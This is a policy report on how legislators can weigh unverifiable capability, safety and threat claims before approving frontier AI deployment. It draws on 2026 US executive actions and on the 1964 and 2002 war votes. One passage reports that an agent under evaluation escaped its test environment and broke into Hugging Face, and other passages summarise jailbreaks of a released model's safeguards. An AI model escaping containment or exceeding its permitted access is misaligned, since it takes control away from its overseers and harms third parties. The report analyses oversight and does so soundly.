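# How legislatures can approve frontier AI deployment when capability and threat claims cannot be fully verified

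## What legislators are asked to approve, and on what claims

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The few companies that build these models, along with government departments and campaigners, now ask legislators for laws that would allow their use, set conditions on it, or stop it. These requests rest on claims about what a model can do, how safe it is, or what will happen if the law doesn't change, and few legislators can test them.

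As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. However, the executive branch has restricted some models through export controls and runs a voluntary review under a June 2026 executive order. Three bills, none of them law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

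### Where the frontier begins

The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, defines frontier models by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, so a model that qualifies this year will drop out as better ones arrive. A statute needs a more stable definition, and drafters have proposed several. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any model that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, including later fine-tuning. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets thresholds in dollars. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), training must cost over $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year. European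 Union rules start from lower computing thresholds and let officials designate smaller models individually, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

A compute threshold of this kind can miss the models it is meant to cover. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The threshold would exclude those models, and the July text lets the regulator raise it but not lower it. Whether a law applies at all can therefore depend on a figure that the developer holds, and someone has to check that figure before any debate about safety begins.

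### The stages of deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, and it usually happens in steps, starting with the developer's own staff and systems. A law can easily leave out this internal deployment. The July FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as supplying a model to third parties, and handles internal use separately, as something a company's published safety framework must address. But a model can cause harm before its release. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, that month, an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The agent was running on two of the company's models, one an unreleased prototype. A rule that took effect only at public release would have come too late for this incident.

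Developers often give selected customers access next. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos Preview as a "gated research preview" to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

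Government use is a separate stage with its own contracts, and it is often secret. OpenAI, for example, has a contract to supply AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems. The July FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a legislature that wants limits on government use has to write those limits elsewhere.

When the public gets a model through a website or a paid connection, the developer still holds the model and can withdraw it. Anthropic had to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 because of a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complying meant disabling both models for every customer. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model in this way, because anyone can download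 its trained parameters and keep them. Approval of an open-weight release is therefore permanent in practice, even if the statute allows it to be revoked.

### What a legislature can grant

A licensing power makes release unlawful until an official approves it. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would apply that rule to models. Representative Pramila Jayapal would also license companies. Under her framework, no AI firm valued at $1 billion or more could do business without a charter from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

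Under a blocking law, a company may release a model unless an official stops it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development where it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If officials cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, the company can still release it under a blocking law but not under a licensing law.

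A duty to undergo testing is weaker than either power. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that a federal office test the most powerful models before release, but the office could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that such a requirement constrains developers only as far as the office has the staff and tools to keep up. Public discussion has blurred this distinction. Before the June executive order, some officials compared the planned review to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US drug regulator, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the signed text rules out any mandatory licence.

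Legislators also grant authority and money for government use of AI. In the United States, they usually do this through the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. In March 2026, Senate Democrats were drafting limits on AI in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance with that bill in mind, according to an Axios story that Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026) republished. Legislators vote separately on money for testers. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that a House discussion draft would give the federal testing office a statutory basis and funds. Without such funding, a testing duty may have very little effect.

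### The people who make and check the claims

The leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build advanced models. Developers make their claims mostly in two kinds of document that LawAI describes. Safety frameworks explain how a company assesses and addresses catastrophic risk, and model cards accompany a particular release. Among executive agencies, the Commerce Department restricts models through export controls, and the Defense Department uses them.

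The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing office within the Commerce Department, examines models by agreement with their developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models fall under the voluntary review, with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, tests models and publishes research on how to test them. Outside auditors, such as the Berkeley nonprofit METR, examine what developers agree to show them.

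Committees take evidence and write the bills, and in Congress they divide AI among themselves. One broad House draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills, Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). After the November elections, some incoming chairs lobbied against a single AI panel to protect their jurisdictions, Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). For now, a claim about hacking and a claim about China may reach different members, with different staff, even when both concern the same model.

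### Capability, safety and threat

A capability claim states what a model can or cannot do. For example, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including flaws in every major operating system.

A safety claim is about the model together with its safeguards, so it needs a different test from a capability claim. For instance, a developer might state that its model, with filters switched on, will not help a customer break into a bank. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is a sensible way to learn what the underlying model can do, but officials learn little from it about whether the filters on the finished product work. The statement "Government testers examined this model" may therefore be true even if the testers did not check the safety claim.

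The legal standard for a safety claim may also be lower than a lay reader would expect. The July FRONTIER Act counts risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that the model will materially contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. An auditor who calls a developer's precautions acceptable under the Act is therefore forecasting the model's benefits as well as its dangers.

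Threat claims are forecasts of what a rival state, a criminal or an AI system will do unless the legislature grants some authority. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade", and critics of the industry used warnings like this to press for new powers. President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". That denial is also a forecast and needs as much evidence as the warning.

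Either side of a vote can use any of these claims. Anthropic announced that it was giving selected partners access to a model because the hacking ability that makes it dangerous in the wrong hands also makes it invaluable to defenders. The same announcement started the process that led to the June executive order, and export controls on Anthropic's models followed ten days after the order. Safety claims can also support either side. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, wanted models "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", a standard under which a convincing safety claim would win permission. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports his argument that many of the best-informed people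 say nobody can control the technology.

US politicians have cited rivalry with China in the same year to argue against review and for restrictions on chip sales. Trump withdrew an earlier version of the June order amid concern that it could hinder US competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. He said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). By November, members of both parties were citing China in support of a permanent ban on selling it the most advanced chips.

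Those making the claims also have money at stake, though it is not always clear which policies would benefit them. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September, Trump asked when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In June, The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* had suggested one possible motive for OpenAI's request for mandatory testing, which was that such rules would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the US market. It also said that OpenAI's safety concerns were probably genuine. A financial motive is a reason to look for outside evidence, but it does not settle whether a claim is true.

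### Unchecked and uncheckable

Some claims lack outside evidence only because nobody has checked them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Until an auditor reports, a signatory's assurance that its controls work is an unchecked claim, and a legislature can reasonably ask for the check before it votes. Other claims will remain partly uncertain even after thorough investigation, and the legislature has to decide what to do while that uncertainty lasts. Claimants have some reason to present a claim that could be checked as one that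 can't be settled, because an audit is expensive and may produce unfavorable findings.

Secrecy is the most common obstacle to checking these claims, though a committee with the right clearances might get past it where the public cannot. In November 2026 METR reported, after seeing internal data and interviewing staff, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR's earlier *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* also noted that an Anthropic risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence. Governments also withhold evidence. Anthropic says the June directive against its models came without specific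 details of the security concern behind it.

A security clearance cannot help legislators verify predictions, because the evidence does not exist yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Incidents and trends can make that figure look more or less reasonable, but no test in 2026 can confirm it. Claims about a rival's current models are different because the evidence already exists, though the rival may control access to it. American testers can download and examine a Chinese open-weight model, but not one that a Chinese laboratory keeps private.

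The remaining obstacle is the number of tests required. One good demonstration can prove that a model is able to do something, but proving that it is unable would mean ruling out every prompt, tool and amount of computing that a determined user might try. The amount of computing alone makes a large difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the cap on how much computing an AI agent may use on a task changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A failure under a tight cap therefore supports only the claim that the model could not do the task within that cap, and a legislator who hears only "the model cannot do this" cannot tell how tight the cap was.

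## How the US executive has reviewed and restricted AI models without a statute

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration decided when some of the most capable American models could reach users, although Congress had passed no law for that purpose. It relied on an executive order, export controls and requests to individual companies.

### The June order

President Trump signed an order on 2 June asking developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they share it with other "trusted partners". These are outside organisations that get early access, partly so that critical infrastructure can be secured first. The developer and officials choose them together. An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

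Because the classified benchmark measures only hacking ability, the review would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

Under the licensing clause in the White House's published text, nothing in the section on model review authorises a mandatory licence or permit. This clause limits only that section, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had already asked whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. It added that classified thresholds would let officials widen or narrow the review without telling anyone.

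A fair argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that developers could train their models on a published test and attackers could learn from it. But within about a week of the signing, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI, the government's main civilian tester, kept testing models internally but could not tell the public what it had found when the first dispute over a model arose.

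### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic says the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

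Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials to say that his researchers had used Fable 5 to get "information that could be used in cyberattacks" (Wall Street Journal, relayed by SiliconANGLE, 2026). SiliconANGLE also described a separate jailbreak by AISI, which after two more days of testing sometimes let the model take several steps of a malicious task. It was unclear whether AISI's result influenced the government's decision.

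Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify pulling a product from everyone. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed when it later sued for the government's records. The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too.

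The government gave two different reasons. In the letter, Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. In conversation, officials told the company about the jailbreak. The first reason is a threat claim about foreign governments and the second is a safety claim about Fable's filters, so evidence for one does little to support the other. It is also hard to see why a flaw in Fable's filters would justify restricting Mythos 5, which already had fewer filters.

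Anthropic at first received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Once it had Amazon's report, it ran the same tasks on weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the examples in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. However, Anthropic ran these tests while its best products were off the market. The tests also covered only what Amazon had reported, so they don't settle what AISI's stronger version could do.

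More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The case for acting quickly was that the models were already in use, so if officials were right about foreign intelligence services, each week of consultation would have left those services with access. Anthropic replied that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases.

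### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. For Lutnick's letter, the department also relied on a power to control emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

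The legal basis has at least two weak points, both of which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, but his order covered foreign nationals from every country. He also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The other difficulty is whether using Fable 5 over the internet involves an "export". Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses the model online receives answers to their questions, not the trained parameters. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access alone to a technology is not a release.

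The department would probably reply that foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation, so giving them access slowly hands over the technology. The Review doubts this argument would succeed, because engineers can also, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as this kind of release. The Review calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

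On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with developers in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to throw out the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never ruled on the order, and the department remains free to use the same legal theory again.

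### How the models came back

White House officials first told WIRED that they would allow a re-release only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said that might be impossible. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had said that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and no amount of testing can show that safeguards will never fail.

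The administration settled for much less. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that talks had brought "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards against diversion were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities without a licence. Lau and colleagues put the list at roughly 100 US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. Protect Democracy says neither the names nor the selection criteria are public. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models but reserved the right to "reevaluate" if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The controls remain lifted, and the reservation still applies.

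Anthropic had made one technical change in the meantime, training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government testing. Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

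The new classifier addresses the claim about the jailbreak but is much less relevant to the claim about foreign military intelligence. Lutnick did not explain in his public remark what had changed about the intelligence concern.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because CAISI had stopped publishing, the public learned of this finding from Anthropic itself. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place on 12 June, which weakens the case for the order.

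Anthropic had another reason to distrust the process. Earlier in the year, the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. There is no public evidence that this dispute influenced the June order, but outsiders could not rule it out because the department had published no criteria for restricting a model.

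### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had not planned to restrict access to GPT-5.6, but did so for about two weeks after the White House asked it to. The White House vetted the US companies and organisations that got the model first. In a leaked memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not the company's "preferred" way to release a model and that he hoped to agree a more "sustainable" approach with the government.

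Lau and colleagues mention no specific finding about GPT-5.6 that prompted the request, and no legal order behind it. A request doesn't need a statute and is difficult to challenge in court. This one still had some force because OpenAI had just watched the administration shut down a competitor's best models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, made this connection in July, when he told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026).

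Dean Ball, the main author of the 2025 federal AI plan, said the administration's approval requirements "change constantly" and were secret even from the administration. He had an interest in the matter because he was about to join OpenAI, but he also knew the administration from the inside.

### What Congress asked and what it heard

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order against Anthropic, which they knew about from public accounts and conversations with experts. They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, the technical evaluations behind it, and the names of the people who had prepared those evaluations (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models on the market had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance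 to fix the problem first, and who could restore access. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session and requested a reply by 26 June. No reply appears to be public.

Kessler addressed a few of these points at a budget hearing in July. He said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but told Representative Pramila Jayapal that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was CAISI's work.

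So members learned which office was responsible for assessing models, but not what it had found about these two models. The only public account of CAISI's view is Anthropic's, and it favours Anthropic. CAISI may have told officials something different before 12 June, or officials may have relied on intelligence that CAISI's testers never saw. A committee could find out by asking for the assessment and its date.

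Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on model releases, but he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

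On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to ask for an unclassified account of how the administration limits access to models, with a classified annex if necessary. According to MeriTalk, they called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and argued that it could push customers towards Chinese open-weight models. That argument is also a threat claim. The senators wanted a law and asked for an answer within 30 days. Again, no answer appears to be public.

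CAISI has become harder to rely on. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Congress had begun asking in August why the center no longer published. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

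### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, but the official would not describe the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official did not claim that the text was classified, and told reporters that "just because things are unclassified" does not mean the government has to broadcast them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

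Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people whom officials briefed the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open-weight models, even though nobody can recall those after release. During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product, which would help with checking safety claims because the safeguards would be nearly final.

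A month later, on 9 September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that there was still no public standard for reporting incidents and that companies were unsure how to engage with the government or who would see their models. One source summarized the official definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean".

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything under President Biden. Semafor also reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the text (Americans for Responsible Innovation,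 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It said it wanted to know only the review's rules, participants and legal authority, and was not seeking the classified benchmarks.

On 30 October the government told the group it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small website's account of the government's index, lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July among them. Most of the other records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. The government says it took those partners' names from confidential customer lists, which is a reasonable ground for withholding the names but not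 the rules.

The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the August remark, unless officials classified some or all of the text afterwards. The government pointed to a draft executive order from May for the legal authority, but withheld that too, partly as legal advice. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

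The administration needed Congress for one part of the June order, a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE where companies and agencies share information about software flaws and fix them. It launched on 14 July. Protect Democracy argues that companies can share this information safely only because a 2015 law shields them from liability. When the group sued, that shield was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official had acknowledged that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Legislators could have asked to see the programme's terms before voting to extend the shield, but the index of withheld records lists no document that sets them out.

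### The September accord and the SI Force

In the autumn the White House turned to promises from the companies. The September accord is a single page, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around early February 2027.

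Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, has said that the government will not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance. He argued against a general slowdown because rival countries would carry on.

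Under the accord, the companies have until 31 December 2026 to each hire their own external auditors and to announce how they will stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA.

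## How threat claims reach legislators, and what past votes show

Members of Congress rarely see the evidence for a threat firsthand. They rely on briefings in secure rooms, written estimates, committee testimony or demonstrations of a model, often from people with a stake in the vote. In 1964 and again in 2002, Congress authorised war on the basis of secondhand claims that turned out to be wrong.

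### What each channel leaves out

In a classified briefing, the briefer chooses which conclusions members hear. Members can ask questions, but they seldom see the underlying reports, and they can't repeat what they heard to an outside expert who might spot a flaw. Even so, a briefing can feel like the best source available. Senator John Kerry read only a summary of the main intelligence report before the Iraq vote because, he said, he had got the information "straight" from senior officials, according to The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*.

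A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a question of national security. The agencies negotiate the wording, and any agency that still disagrees can add a footnote, so members of Congress can see the dissent if they read the footnotes. The raw reports usually don't reach Congress, and managers who approve intelligence papers often haven't reviewed them either, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

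Testimony has one clear advantage because lying to Congress is a crime. But a witness can always say that another office has the answer, as Jeffrey Kessler did in July 2026 when House members asked who had analysed Anthropic's models. Informal sessions are even less rigorous. In April, AP watched a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable with AI executives and academics. Members asked about chatbots in federal offices, fake pornographic images, energy use, and military models that might refuse lethal orders on moral grounds. One asked whether the AI race was "engineering our own destruction", and the founder of a technology think tank replied that he didn't think AI would kill us. The session covered too many subjects for anyone to test either view.

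A company demonstration can be very persuasive because legislators see an ability for themselves, but they don't see the failed attempts or the tasks the company considered and dropped.

### Iraq in 2002

In September 2002, President George W. Bush was seeking authority to go to war with Iraq, claiming that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear programme. US intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to these weapons. Between 9 and 17 September, four Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for one, and the agencies finished it on 1 October.

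Estimates typically take three to six months. To write this one in about three weeks, officials borrowed language from existing papers, circulated a draft on 23 September and met the agencies' analysts for one all-day session two days later. They skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official later told the committee's staff that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". The classified text reached Congress on the evening of 1 October, according to NNBW's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*, and the House voted nine days later.

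The estimate did contain dissents. The State and Energy departments disputed the CIA's view that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The Air Force thought Iraq's small drones probably had some purpose other than spreading germs. A State Department analyst also disagreed with the judgment on drones but did not join the Air Force's footnote. He attributed this to the speed of the process, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2004 report.

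The drafters used firmer language in the opening summary than in the pages that followed, so anyone who read only the summary missed much of the doubt. They wrote there that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". CIA analysts later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that "we judge" or "we assess" should have come before that claim.

Many senators read only the summary or relied on briefings. The full estimate was 92 pages long, and senators had to go to a secure room in the Capitol to read it. PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book* cites a 2004 *Washington Post* report that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. When The Hill later asked senators, 22 said they had read it all. A former senior intelligence aide put the number below ten, and the committee says no record exists. Senators who read the estimate didn't all reach the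 same conclusion. Patrick Leahy said the findings were enough to make him vote against the war, while Pat Roberts came away believing Iraq had the weapons.

The public got a separate, unclassified version with fewer caveats. In the classified version, the agencies admitted before giving their estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile that they had "little specific information" about it. They left that admission out of the public version. The Senate committee criticized changes of this kind more sharply than anything else about the public version, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

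On 10 October the House passed the war resolution by 296–133, and the Senate followed just after midnight by 77–23. Senators had already rejected several proposals to tie the authority more closely to the evidence (Congressional Research Service, *Iraq*, 2002). Richard Durbin's proposal to authorise force against an "imminent threat" from Iraq's weapons, rather than a "continuing threat posed by Iraq", lost 30–70. Carl Levin's proposal to make the authority depend on a new UN resolution lost 24–75. Robert Byrd's proposal to end the authority after 12 months, unless certain conditions were met, lost 31–66.

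In the preamble to the *Authorization for Use of Military Force Against Iraq Resolution of 2002*, Congress stated as fact that Iraq still possessed significant chemical and biological weapons capability. The resolution required the president to send Congress a formal determination that diplomacy alone would not protect the United States or would probably not enforce the UN's resolutions, and that using force was consistent with the fight against terrorism. He did not have to show that the weapons existed, and he could send the determination up to 48 hours after using force.

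After the invasion of Iraq, search teams found no weapons stockpiles. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence then spent a year reviewing the prewar intelligence. Its staff interviewed more than 200 people and obtained over 30,000 pages of documents beyond those the agencies first supplied. The committee concluded that most of the prewar estimate's major judgments overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them, although the judgments about ballistic missiles were reasonable.

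The committee found that some of the claims rested on very little evidence. The agencies had estimated a chemical stockpile of up to 500 metric tons, largely because they judged that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment was based largely on sightings of a particular tanker truck. The claim about mobile germ laboratories came mostly from one informant whom US agencies had never been able to question directly. The committee blamed the exaggeration on a shared assumption that Iraq had the weapons, which was so strong that the agencies didn't use their own procedures for challenging assumptions. It found no evidence that political pressure was the cause.

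The committee also concluded that more time would have fixed only minor inaccuracies. Some analysts were less sure, and one from the Energy Department thought a slower process might have brought contrary evidence into the discussion. But the same people, working from the same assumption, could easily have reached the same answer after another three months. It would probably have helped more if a senator had asked the agencies before the vote for any intelligence that contradicted their conclusions. The committee's staff made that request in October 2003 and received the intelligence about a month later.

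Doubting the claim about Iraq's weapons looked risky in 2002. The September 11 attacks were a year old, and the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War. An election was weeks away, and some members feared that voters would think them unpatriotic. But waiting would have carried little risk. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November and found no weapons work at a vaccine institute that the agencies had listed as a suspected germ-weapons plant. International nuclear inspectors found that the aluminium tubes were consistent with Iraq's explanation that they were for artillery rockets. CIA analysts rejected that finding, and the president did not need another vote to go to war. The war began in March 2003 and killed nearly 4,500 American troops and far more Iraqis.

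### The Gulf of Tonkin in 1964

Byrd and other opponents compared the Iraq resolution to the one Congress had passed on Vietnam in 1964. On 4 August that year, the Johnson administration reported that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, two days after a real attack there. On 7 August the House voted 416–0, and the Senate 88–2, to let the president use armed force in Southeast Asia.

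Robert Hanyok, a historian at the NSA, later concluded that no attack had taken place on 4 August. He found that NSA staff had mistranslated and misinterpreted some North Vietnamese messages, and had then left most of the contrary intercepts out of their reports to senior officials. The agency declassified his study in 2005, more than 40 years after the vote.

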